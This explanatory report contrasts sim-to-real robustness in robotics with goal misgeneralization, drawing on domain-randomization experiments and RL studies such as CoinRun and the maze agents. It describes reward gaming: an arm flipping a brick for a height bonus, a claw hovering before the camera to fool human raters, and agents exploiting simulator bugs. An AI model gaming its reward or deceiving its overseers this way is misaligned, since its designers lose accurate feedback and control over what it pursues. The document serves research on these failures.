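# Robustness in sim-to-real robotics and goal misgeneralization: why the first does not solve the second

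## What is the difference between losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal?

In sim-to-real transfer, engineers train a robot's control program in a computer simulation and then run it on real hardware. Simulated practice is cheap, fast and safe, and Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, credit it with much of the recent progress in walking robots, robot hands, and drones that have beaten human racing champions. The usual worry is that a skill learned in simulation will not work on hardware. The term "goal misgeneralization" comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with AI systems that pursue unintended goals. It describes a different failure, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not want, even though they gave it correct feedback throughout training.

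The two subjects share a vocabulary that comes mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug, with positive reward for getting the mug into the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training produces a policy, the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust this rule. After training, the policy normally stays fixed and turns camera images into movements, so the reward no longer needs to be measured.

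The training distribution is the range of situations an agent meets in training, together with how often it meets each. A distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones it meets later. A robot that learned in simulation always faces some shift, because no simulator copies the world exactly. Real joints flex, battery voltage drops under load, and friction varies from floor to floor. Roboticists call these differences the reality gap. A common remedy is domain randomization, which means training on many simulated variants that randomly vary properties such as friction, mass or lighting.

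### A cup on the left shelf

Suppose engineers want a robot arm to fetch a cup. They train it in a simulated room with two shelves and reward it only for bringing the cup back. In nearly every training run, the cup is on the left shelf because the person who built the scene tended to put it there, without intending to teach the arm anything by it. After enough training, the arm brings back the cup almost every time. The engineers then move the policy to a new room, where the cup is on the right shelf and the left shelf is empty.

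The arm may fumble because the light is different or the joints are stiffer than in simulation, so the gripper jerks, stalls or knocks against the wood. This is a capability failure, meaning that the agent no longer acts competently in the new situation.

It may also turn to the right shelf and fetch the cup, which is what everybody hoped for.

The robot may instead reach for the empty left shelf as smoothly and accurately as before, close its gripper on air and return without the cup. The policy behaves as though the task had been "reach for the left shelf", which in training required nearly the same movements as "fetch the cup". An unintended goal like this is called a proxy goal. The new room is a distinguishing situation, one where pursuing the proxy goal scores badly on the intended goal.

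The arm that fumbles and the arm that smoothly reaches for the left shelf by mistake both score zero, so we can't tell them apart by score alone. But they need different repairs. More gripping practice would help the first arm, while the second would grip better but still reach for the left shelf.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed versions of both failures. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order it did not know at the start. During training it often shared the world with an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it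 around the obstacles as skilfully as it had followed the expert, and kept doing so despite repeated penalties, even though it could see its past rewards.

The distinction matters partly because the agent scored far worse with the anti-expert than a policy that moves at random. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas a capability failure risks only accidents of incompetence. With heavy machines, those accidents can still be serious. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy that transfers badly can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby, and a fumbling arm may well do more damage than one that has learned the wrong goal and grasps at air. The argument that competent failures are worse is strongest for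 highly capable systems.

### What "goal" means here

The definition that Shah and colleagues give has two parts, and both rest on behaviour that an observer could in principle check.

They call a system capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. A little extra training on a small amount of data would count as quick tuning. (They present this as provisional, and "quickly" is obviously elastic.) They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the new setting, three things hold together:

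- the system has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could have achieved the intended goal. The arm might reach smoothly for the left shelf because its camera cannot pick out a cup in the new room's light, a problem that no quick tuning would fix. The movement would look exactly like the third outcome in the story, but it would be a capability failure because the arm could not have fetched the cup.

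Langosco and colleagues use a different definition. They ask whether the recorded movements are more probable if they came from an agent optimizing some reward or from a device following a fixed rule with no objective. If the agent explanation fits better and the intended reward is low, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. The half-blind arm could qualify under that test. The other definition is stricter and seems more useful for robots, because it excludes perception faults, and a robot's sensors are often the first thing to go wrong in a new place.

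Neither definition implies that the system wants anything. Shah and colleagues say that theirs requires no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue it. Their simplest example is a toy flight-booking assistant that learns only three numbers, the weights it gives to cost, stops and night flights. The user, Alice, dislikes all three, stops most of all. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the weights 1, −5 and 2 explain her past bookings equally well. An assistant that learns the second set picks the flight she would like least, an expensive one at night. Saying that the assistant "pursues expensive night flights" is a compact and accurate way to predict what it will book, and it doesn't imply that the assistant desires those flights.

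Training selects a policy by its score on the training situations. If two policies score equally well there but behave differently elsewhere, which one training selects depends on the built-in leanings of the network and the training algorithm, or on chance, such as the random numbers from which training started. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a formal result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. Ambiguity makes the wrong goal possible without making it likely. In the cup example, the ambiguity is not quite complete, since in a few training runs the cup stood elsewhere and reaching left earned nothing. The feedback in those runs was correct, but there was very little of it.

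*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence that a policy can pursue a goal outside its training distribution, rather than just behave erratically. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, some on one target and others on two in sequence. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, in pairings it had not seen in training, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, and used the scores to predict the rest. They correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object about 90% of the time, which would not have been possible if the agents had behaved erratically. These are toy mazes, and a stable ranking of crosses over rings is a modest sort of goal, but the agents'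 behaviour outside training was structured enough to measure and predict.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their best-known robotic example, a simulated arm was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but it flipped the red brick over instead and collected reward for having the brick's bottom face high up. A co-author later explained more exactly, in a LessWrong discussion of *Specification gaming*, that the arm earned a fixed bonus for grasping the red brick with its bottom face more than 3 cm up, and that flipping the brick was the easy way to get it.

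The cup story would be a case of specification gaming if the engineers rewarded the arm whenever its gripper was closed and raised above a shelf, assuming it would be holding a cup. An arm that lifted its empty gripper would then earn full reward in the training room, from the start. In the original story, the reward was right, the arm did fetch the cup in training, and the trouble began only when the room changed. Shah and colleagues describe this as the difference between incorrect feedback and underspecified feedback. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes between a developer giving a system an imperfect proxy for the intended goal and the system drawing the wrong general lesson from its training data.

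An attentive observer can in principle catch specification gaming during training, because the bad behaviour is already occurring and earning reward, but the observer may be fooled. Dharna and colleagues retell a case in which people watched video clips of a simulated claw and judged whether it was grasping an object. Their judgements served as the reward. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp in the clips, so people mistakenly rewarded it.

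Classifying a failure requires knowing what feedback the model received in training as well as how it behaved, and sometimes that feedback is unknown. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which still gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If the raters mostly saw innocent questions, the model may have learned the proxy goal of giving informative answers, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first during training and may have rewarded harmful answers too, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

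### When the simulator is wrong

A policy can also earn its reward by exploiting mistakes in the simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues note that policies may do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies". One case that Dharna and colleagues collect comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which the seekers learned to climb on a box and surf it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the physics engine let them apply a force to themselves even when they were not on the ground.

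The opportunity grows when the simulator is itself a neural network that predicts what happens next. In another case from the same collection, an agent trained inside a learned model of the video game Doom found a way of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. This worked only because the model's predictions were wrong in that situation. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found a related problem when he trained walking policies inside learned models of a four-legged robot and then ran them in a separate physics simulation. Every model he had trained from scratch yielded policies that fell over or stood still, even though one of those models made more accurate one-step predictions of the test physics than the published model that did yield walking policies. Singh ran no tests on hardware.

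Researchers disagree about how to classify cases where a policy exploits flaws in its simulator. Krakovna and colleagues count simulator bugs as a type of specification gaming because they consider the choice of training environment part of specifying the task. Dharna and colleagues put flawed rewards and flawed environments in separate groups but call the boundary fuzzy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses "reality gap" and "simulator exploitation" as names for the same phenomenon. Distinguishing them is useful, because a simulator can differ from the world without any policy exploiting the difference.

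In the cup example, the arm might exploit a simulator error that lets its fingers sink slightly into the cup's wall, so that the cup sticks to them and the arm never learns a proper grip. On real hardware, the cup drops. The engineers see this failure the first time they try, and a better contact model would prevent it. Goal misgeneralization can happen without any such error. If the simulated room has the cup on the left shelf, the arm would learn the left-shelf habit just as well in a flawless simulator as in a crude one.

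### What a successful transfer can establish

Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap, a difference between two environments, from the performance gap, a difference in how one policy fares in them. Write J for a policy's expected return, that is, the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The performance gap of a policy π is

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

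and they state the aim of sim-to-real transfer as making this number small. (An arm that never moves has a gap of zero, so in practice people want a small gap and a high return together.)

Suppose the engineers build a real room that matches the simulated one, with the cup on the left shelf, and test two policies in it. One policy goes to wherever the cup is, and the other goes to the left shelf. If their motor skills transfer, both bring back the cup, earn a high return and show almost no performance gap. By the field's own measure, both transfers succeeded, but the engineers still can't tell which policy they have. A real room with the cup on the right would separate the two. Even then, success would be evidence against only the left-shelf proxy, because a policy that fetches any pale object at shelf height would also pass.

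*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) divides the reality gap into four parts: dynamics, observation, distribution and objective. Distribution covers objects, layouts and tasks that were not in training, and objective covers simulated success that is not real success. The cup on the right shelf falls under distribution. But that category includes both an arm that fumbles and an arm that moves smoothly to the wrong place, so telling them apart takes another measurement. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a paper on training methods, has a workable approach. It reports how well each policy still performs in situations where the intended and proxy goals agree, and also scores the policy on the proxy goal, which is not used in training. For the arm, that means checking that it can still fetch a cup from the left shelf of the new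 room, and counting how often it reaches for that shelf when the cup is somewhere else.

The question for the rest of this report is therefore what an observer can conclude about a policy's learned goal from seeing its skill transfer from a simulator to a real robot.

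## How does domain randomization make robot skills survive outside the simulator?

The conclusions an observer can draw from a successful transfer depend on what the training varied. Roboticists can deal with the reality gap by making the simulator more accurate or by training a policy to tolerate the simulator's errors, as domain randomization does. Most projects do some of both, because the errors have too many sources to remove them all.

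Aljalbout and colleagues sort these errors into four groups. The dynamics are wrong because simulators treat most objects as perfectly rigid and model contact between surfaces with simple formulas, so a simulated grip may hold where a real one slips. Sensing and appearance are wrong because simulated cameras leave out lens flare and fine texture, and because simulated noise usually has a fixed spread, whereas real noise changes with movement, temperature and light. Actuation is wrong because many simulated motors deliver the commanded force instantly, while real motors lag and the manufacturer's firmware may filter the command. The last group, system design, includes late or lost messages between computers and safety stops that exist only on the real machine.

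Engineers can measure the real robot and tune the simulator to match, which roboticists call system identification. But friction changes with dust, and motors weaken with wear. With domain randomization, engineers don't need to know the exact friction or motor strength, only a range that contains it. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 1995, when Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first sim-to-real transfer.

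### One policy for many simulators

Write ξ for a complete list of simulator settings, such as masses, friction and delays, and θ for the adjustable weights of the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the θ that earns the highest expected return in one simulator. Domain randomization draws ξ at random from a distribution p(ξ), which the engineers choose, and maximizes

J(θ) = E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ E_τ [ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] ]

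The inner expectation averages over the runs τ that the policy produces in one simulator. At each step t, the robot is in state s_t, takes action a_t and earns reward r, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The outer expectation averages over simulators. Because the objective is an average, a policy can do badly in a rare simulator and still score almost as well overall.

Three experiments involving OpenAI researchers show how this worked in practice. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues taught an arm to push a puck across a table (*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, 2017). Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues taught a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018). Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues taught the same model of hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019).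 All three groups trained their policies entirely in simulation.

| Experiment | What varied in simulation | How the policy received its goal | What counted as success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck (Peng and colleagues) | 95 quantities, including masses, friction, damping, table height, motor gains, control delay and sensor noise | Coordinates of a random point on the table, new in every episode | Puck within 7 cm of the point when the episode ends |
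| Block (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | Object size, masses, friction, damping, gravity, motor strength, delays and sensor noise; for the cameras, lighting, materials and viewpoint | The rotation still needed to reach a target orientation, with a new target after each success | Targets reached in a row, up to 50, before a drop or 80 seconds without success |
| Rubik's cube (Akkaya and colleagues) | Similar quantities, over ranges that widened automatically | Target orientation and face angles for the next move, chosen by a separate solving program | Moves completed in a fixed sequence of 43 |

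Peng and colleagues' training loop for the puck went as follows.

1. Draw a random target and a random set of physical parameters. Most parameters stay fixed for the episode, while the delay between actions and the sensor noise change at every step.
2. Run the current policy for 100 steps, or about four seconds. The reward is 0 at each step when the puck is at the target and −1 otherwise.
3. Store the run together with its target and parameters.
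4. Pick a stored run. With 80% probability, replace its target with a place the puck actually reached and recompute the rewards, so that a failed push becomes a successful example of pushing somewhere else.
5. Update a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward. The critic receives the true physical parameters, but the policy does not.
6. Adjust the policy towards actions that the critic rates more highly, and start again.

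The critic never runs on the robot, so it can use information that no real robot has. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, which ran in eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

On the real arm, the policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A simpler network without memory succeeded in 67% of 12 trials when trained with randomization and in none of 10 when trained without it. The trials are few, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers had done little to calibrate the simulator, and the real and simulated arms followed visibly different paths when given the same commands.

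Some parameters mattered more than others. When Peng and colleagues stopped varying the delay between actions, success fell to 29%, and without sensor noise it fell to 25%. Fixing the masses of the arm's links reduced success only to 64%. They also taped a packet of chips under the puck, which reduced the friction and changed how it slid, and the original policy still succeeded 91% of the time.

### Working out the physics while acting

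A policy without memory receives only the current state, so it has to push light and heavy pucks in the same way until their positions or speeds differ. A policy with memory can compare its earlier actions with their results and, if a push sent the puck further than usual, make the next one gentler. All three experiments provided this memory with a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next.

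Andrychowicz and colleagues found fairly direct evidence that the memory serves this purpose. The real hand reached a median of 13 targets in a row when the policy had memory and about 3 when it did not. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell from the network's internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, although they had not trained the network to store the block's size.

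Akkaya and colleagues tracked the same ability over time in 10,000 simulated trials of flipping the Rubik's cube. The policy settled at about four seconds per flip, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than its first flip. When they wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. When they changed the physics instead, it also failed more often for a while, probably because it was still acting on what it had inferred about the old physics. They call this "meta-learning", by which they mean only learning about the environment's dynamics, because each policy had one task. The policy adapts to friction, size and broken joints, but it does not use its experience on the robot to revise its goal.

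This robustness takes a lot of training. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed about 3 years of simulated experience to train a policy to turn a block in a single simulator, and about 100 years to reach the same performance with everything randomized. But the policy trained in the single simulator reached a median of zero targets on the real hand.

### Who chooses the ranges

In the puck and block experiments, engineers set the ranges by hand and kept them fixed during training. Muratore and colleagues call this static randomization. In adaptive randomization, the distribution changes during training, often in response to data from the real robot. Adversarial randomization uses an adversary, such as a second agent that pushes the robot to make it fail. An adversary that is too strong makes the task impossible to learn, so engineers have to limit its strength.

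In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) used a second learner to choose the simulator settings. This learner earns reward for finding settings where the policy behaves recognizably differently than in a reference simulator, on the theory that the policy handles those settings badly. In a simulated moon-landing task where only the engine's strength varied, weak engines made landing hardest. Agents that practised more on weak engines did better across the range of engine strengths than agents that practised evenly.

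Akkaya and colleagues' version, automatic domain randomization, starts from a single simulator calibrated to the real hand. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, which start out equal. Every so often the algorithm sets one parameter to one of its limits, draws the others at random and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, the algorithm moves the limit outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, the algorithm moves the limit back in. The simulated physics therefore gets harder only when the policy performs well within the current limits.

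They compared automatic ranges with hand-picked ones on the block task, giving both methods the same network and about 14 days of training. In simulation the two policies performed similarly, averaging 42.5 successes in a row with hand-picked ranges and 40.5 with automatic ones. On the real hand, the policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7 and the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. A much longer automatic run reached 32.0. The researchers also retested the 2018 policy on the hand after modifying both the hardware and the simulation, and its average fell from 18.8 to 4.0. So a policy can transfer well to one robot and then poorly to a slightly altered version of it.

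With the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed at least half of the 43 moves in 60% of trials and all of them in 20%, though there were only ten trials. The cube had built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the policy had to rely on cameras alone, those figures fell to 20% and zero.

The same scheme is still in use. *ADEPT* (2026), a paper on dexterous robot manipulation, varies joint stiffness from half to twice its normal value, among many other quantities, and widens some of the ranges as the success rate rises. But as *Physical AI* points out, the algorithm can adjust only the parameters that someone chose to randomize. If the cup's shelf is not one of them, the cup will stay on the left no matter how far the algorithm widens the ranges for friction and lighting.

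### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved that the method can work without any real-world data, under certain conditions. They treat the simulator as a set of M possible worlds. All the worlds have the same reward rule and differ only in how actions change the state. One of them is the real world, but nobody knows which. Training draws worlds uniformly at random and is assumed to find the policy, with memory, that has the best average return. The quantity they bound is

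Gap(π) = V*_real − V^π_real

where V*_real is the best expected return that any policy could get in the real world and V^π_real is what the policy π gets there. This is the policy's regret, meaning how far its expected return falls short of the best achievable in the same situation. (Some of the training methods in later sections use regret to choose their simulations.) Unlike the performance gap, it is large for an arm that never moves.

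If a task lasts H steps, the worst possible gap grows in proportion to H. Chen and colleagues assume that the robot can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, if it acts well. The gap is then at most of the order of

D √(M³ H log(MH))

which means that the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. If any two worlds also differ noticeably in the outcome of at least one action, the gap grows only as the cube of log H. Without that extra condition, no policy can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of √(DMH).

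The proof helps explain why memory matters. A policy with memory can begin by trying informative actions, rule out the worlds that don't fit its observations, and then act as well as possible in the world that is left. If this policy's gap is at most C in every world, the trained policy's average gap is also at most C, because the trained policy has the best average return. No gap can be negative, so the trained policy's gap in any single world is at most M times C. A policy without memory cannot rule out any worlds, so it may keep losing a little return at every step.

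Real robots do not fit these assumptions well. One assumption is that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible mistakes, but a robot hand that has dropped its block cannot pick it up again. Without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to H. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) adds that the known bounds depend on a finite set of actions, while most robot controllers choose from a continuous range. In addition, no practical training algorithm is guaranteed to find the policy that performs best on average.

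The assumption that matters most for goals is that the real world is one of the simulated ones. Chen and colleagues also treat the case of infinitely many worlds, where the bound takes the form C/ν + Lε. Here ν is the probability that training draws a world within distance ε of the real one, and L limits how quickly the policy's return can change between worlds that close. Suppose the robot arm's real room has the cup on the right, but only one simulated room in a thousand does. If only rooms with the cup on the right count as close to the real one, ν is at most 0.001, and the first term is at least a thousand times C. If no simulated room has the cup on the right, the real room is outside the simulated set and the theorem does not apply.

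The guarantee does cover goals in one sense, because it concerns return on the intended reward. An arm that reached smoothly for the wrong shelf would have as large a gap as an arm that fumbled. But the guarantee covers goals only if situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one were reasonably common in training, and we usually don't know whether they were.

### Where transfer stands in 2026

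Recent experiments often combine reinforcement learning with simulated demonstrations, and several use large pretrained policies. *Zero-HLM* (2026) applies this approach to a humanoid that walks to a table and handles objects there. The policy is a fine-tuned version of GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model. Such models are built on a pretrained vision-language model and turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the standard set-up, a policy trained on 100 simulated demonstrations succeeded 43.3% of the time, about as often as one trained on 100 real demonstrations. The researchers then changed the robot's starting place, the table's location, or the object and goal. Across five such settings, a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations with more variety succeeded 69% of the time, against 23% for the policy trained on 100 real ones. The simulation-trained policy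 had eight times as much data as well as more variety, so the comparison does not show how much the variety contributed.

Appearance is still a weak point. *RoboRender* (2026) uses generated photorealistic video in place of random colours and textures, and reports 71% average success on real robots, about 3.6 times the rate for ordinary visual randomization and 7.1 times the rate for plain simulation. The other two methods never succeeded on tasks that involved opening something. Random colours may be enough for finding a block on a table, but they seem too crude for tasks where the robot needs to see precisely.

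Other studies also found good but patchy transfer. In *ARSTAG* (2026), policies trained on simulated demonstrations with the Diffusion Policy method succeeded in 57.5% to 77.5% of real trials on each of seven tasks. A fine-tuned pretrained model reached 92.5% at grasping a brick. Stacking small blocks, inserting screws and moving from one object to the next in a longer sequence remained difficult. Simulation also works well as a supplement to real data. *Physical AI* describes a study in which training on both raised average success across six real tasks from 45% to 83%.

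Randomization isn't always responsible for successful transfer. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) trained a walking policy on flat ground and then on slopes of up to 20 degrees, and the robot then crossed planks and grassy hills. But in one comparison, a policy trained without any randomization also walked well. A policy trained with varied friction but no slopes sometimes fell on inclined ground.

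### Why these experiments seldom reveal a wrong goal

The failures that Andrychowicz and colleagues describe are dropped blocks and a block that caught its edge in a screw hole. They do not describe the hand skilfully turning the block to the wrong orientation. This may be because the experiments left little room for a wrong goal to develop and would rarely have revealed one, which is a more modest explanation than that varied simulation produces the right goals along with robust skills. It is an inference from the experimental design, and the researchers do not argue for it.

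The arm received the coordinates of the puck's target as an input, and the target moved in every episode. A policy that ignored the input and always pushed the puck to the middle of the table would have scored badly from the start. In the tests on the real arm, targets lay within a square 30 cm across. If they were evenly spread, pushing to the middle would have succeeded about 17% of the time, since a circle with a radius of 7 cm covers about that share of the square. The actual policy succeeded 89% of the time, so the test rules out that proxy goal. In the shelf example, by contrast, the cup's position hardly varied, and the arm could locate the cup only from the camera image.

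The form of the other inputs also helped. The puck's position always arrived in the same places in a list of 52 numbers, so the policy never had to learn which object was the puck. With the Rubik's cube, a conventional program worked out the solution and passed the policy one move at a time. The policy did not need to learn what a solved cube is, so it could not learn a mistaken version of that goal. When the hand turned the wrong face by accident, the best policies usually turned it back and then carried out the original move, as one would expect from a policy that follows the commanded target.

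Domain randomization also works because the task stays the same. Mehta and colleagues write that it may alter any part of the problem except the reward and the discount factor. Muratore and colleagues describe the robot's task as "qualitatively unchanged" while the environment varies. The tests on real hardware also kept the task the same. Peng and colleagues attached the packet of chips, and Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. These tests demand skill, but none separates the intended goal from something that always accompanied it in training.

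Researchers follow that pattern by habit, but the method doesn't require it. Muratore and colleagues note that one can treat the task's settings as part of the simulator's settings, and Chen and colleagues say their results extend easily to rewards that vary from world to world. Engineers could randomize the cues that might become proxy goals just as they randomize friction, provided they thought of those cues.

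Varying the target's position can also leave it unclear what the policy has learned. Suppose a camera-guided arm receives target coordinates, and every target in training has a red marker on it. The policy could learn to use the coordinates or to look for the marker, and either would earn full reward however often the target moved. To find out which it had learned, someone would have to put the marker in one place and the commanded target in another.

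Some of the 2026 experiments change the layout, and they count partly against the explanation. In *ARSTAG*, someone moved a cone by hand while the robot was trying to grasp it, and the robot adjusted and picked it up. A policy that reached for the cone's usual place would have failed. *Zero-HLM* is harder to interpret. When the object and goal changed, the policy trained on real demonstrations succeeded 20% of the time, while the one with broader simulated training succeeded every time. The failed attempts could have been clumsy, or competent movements towards the old location. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that success rates do not show where or why a transfer failed. Robotics experiments may therefore already contain cases of goal misgeneralization that nobody has counted separately.

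The explanation best fits the puck experiment and the two experiments with robot hands. It only partly covers walking, since a robot that just has to cross a slope has no varied target to follow. It is weakest for robots that take written instructions, because their policies must learn which object the words refer to.

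## Can an agent trained on varied environments still learn the wrong goal?

An agent trained on varied environments can still learn the wrong goal. The puck and robot-hand experiments were unlikely to produce this failure, because the target kept changing and the policy received it as an input. To test whether variety alone prevents it, researchers need to vary almost everything between episodes while always pairing the goal with the same cue. After training, they separate the cue from the goal and see where the agent goes. Several groups have done this in simple simulated worlds, and their agents often went to the cue.

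### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues used Procgen, a collection of arcade-style video games in which a program generates every level. Because the layouts keep changing, an agent has to learn general skills rather than memorize a sequence of moves, much as a robot policy does when friction and lighting vary. The agents saw only the screen image and trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

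In one of the games, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

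The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. They counted dying or getting stuck separately from reaching the end without the coin. When the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, agents missed it far less often, and larger shares helped more. So the variety in the other levels had taught the agents to run and jump but not what to run towards. Apart from these extra runs, the training contained no distinguishing situations, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* notes.

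Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and a pool of about 100 million levels. Agents trained with the coin at the end still typically ignored it when it was elsewhere. Agents whose training coins were spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Because the algorithm and network also changed, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of levels, but it makes it unlikely that the original agents failed simply because they had seen too few.

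An agent that always runs to the right will touch some coins by accident, so both groups also tested their agents with the coin made invisible. Shah and colleagues' agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed a visible coin less often than a policy that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin may have influenced their behavior somewhat.

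### Mazes, colours and keys

Procgen's maze game normally puts a piece of cheese in a random place, and the agent, a mouse, earns reward for reaching it. Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese after training, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

They then let the cheese's position vary within a region around the corner and trained agents on regions of different sizes. Agents trained on larger regions were better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers somewhat, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward in training. No fixed amount of variation is enough for every environment, since a narrow band of coin positions corrected the goal in CoinRun but a small region of cheese positions did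 not correct it in the maze.

A policy can respond to both the intended goal and the proxy. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that some channels, or groups of units, in a maze-solving network tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded when the cheese was somewhere else, to steer the mouse there. When they used activity from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, the mouse mostly headed for the top right, where the cheese had been during training.

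In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not succeed by learning a fixed location. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in the way. If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal, but the training reward had not favoured shape over colour.

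Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found a more arbitrary cause for agents' apparent preference for colour over shape. They first noticed that the original game shrank its images before passing them to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. After they removed that difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

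Computer images store red, green and blue in separate channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so in training an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that agents relying on the red channel went for the gem, while those relying on the green channel went for the green line. Further tests only partly supported this explanation. Agents' choices between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and a red line. The training runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. The same training procedure can therefore produce equally skilled agents with different goals.

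In Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game, the agent learned to pursue collecting keys, which was only a step towards the intended goal of opening chests. The agent collects keys in a maze, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. Every key was useful in training, where there were twice as many chests as keys, but the test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displays the keys it already had.

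An agent can also create the distinguishing situation through its own skill. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. A shield destroys the monster that runs into it. They trained one agent in 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present and shields were worth having. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step ones. A robot policy trained in short episodes could go wrong in a similar way when it runs for longer, even if nobody changes the room.

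### The policy and its critic can learn different proxies

An agent that runs past the coin might be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end. Both goals fit the training levels equally well. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun policy (the "actor") with its critic, the network that predicts future reward.

Researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. It predicted much more reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an actor maximizing that prediction would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

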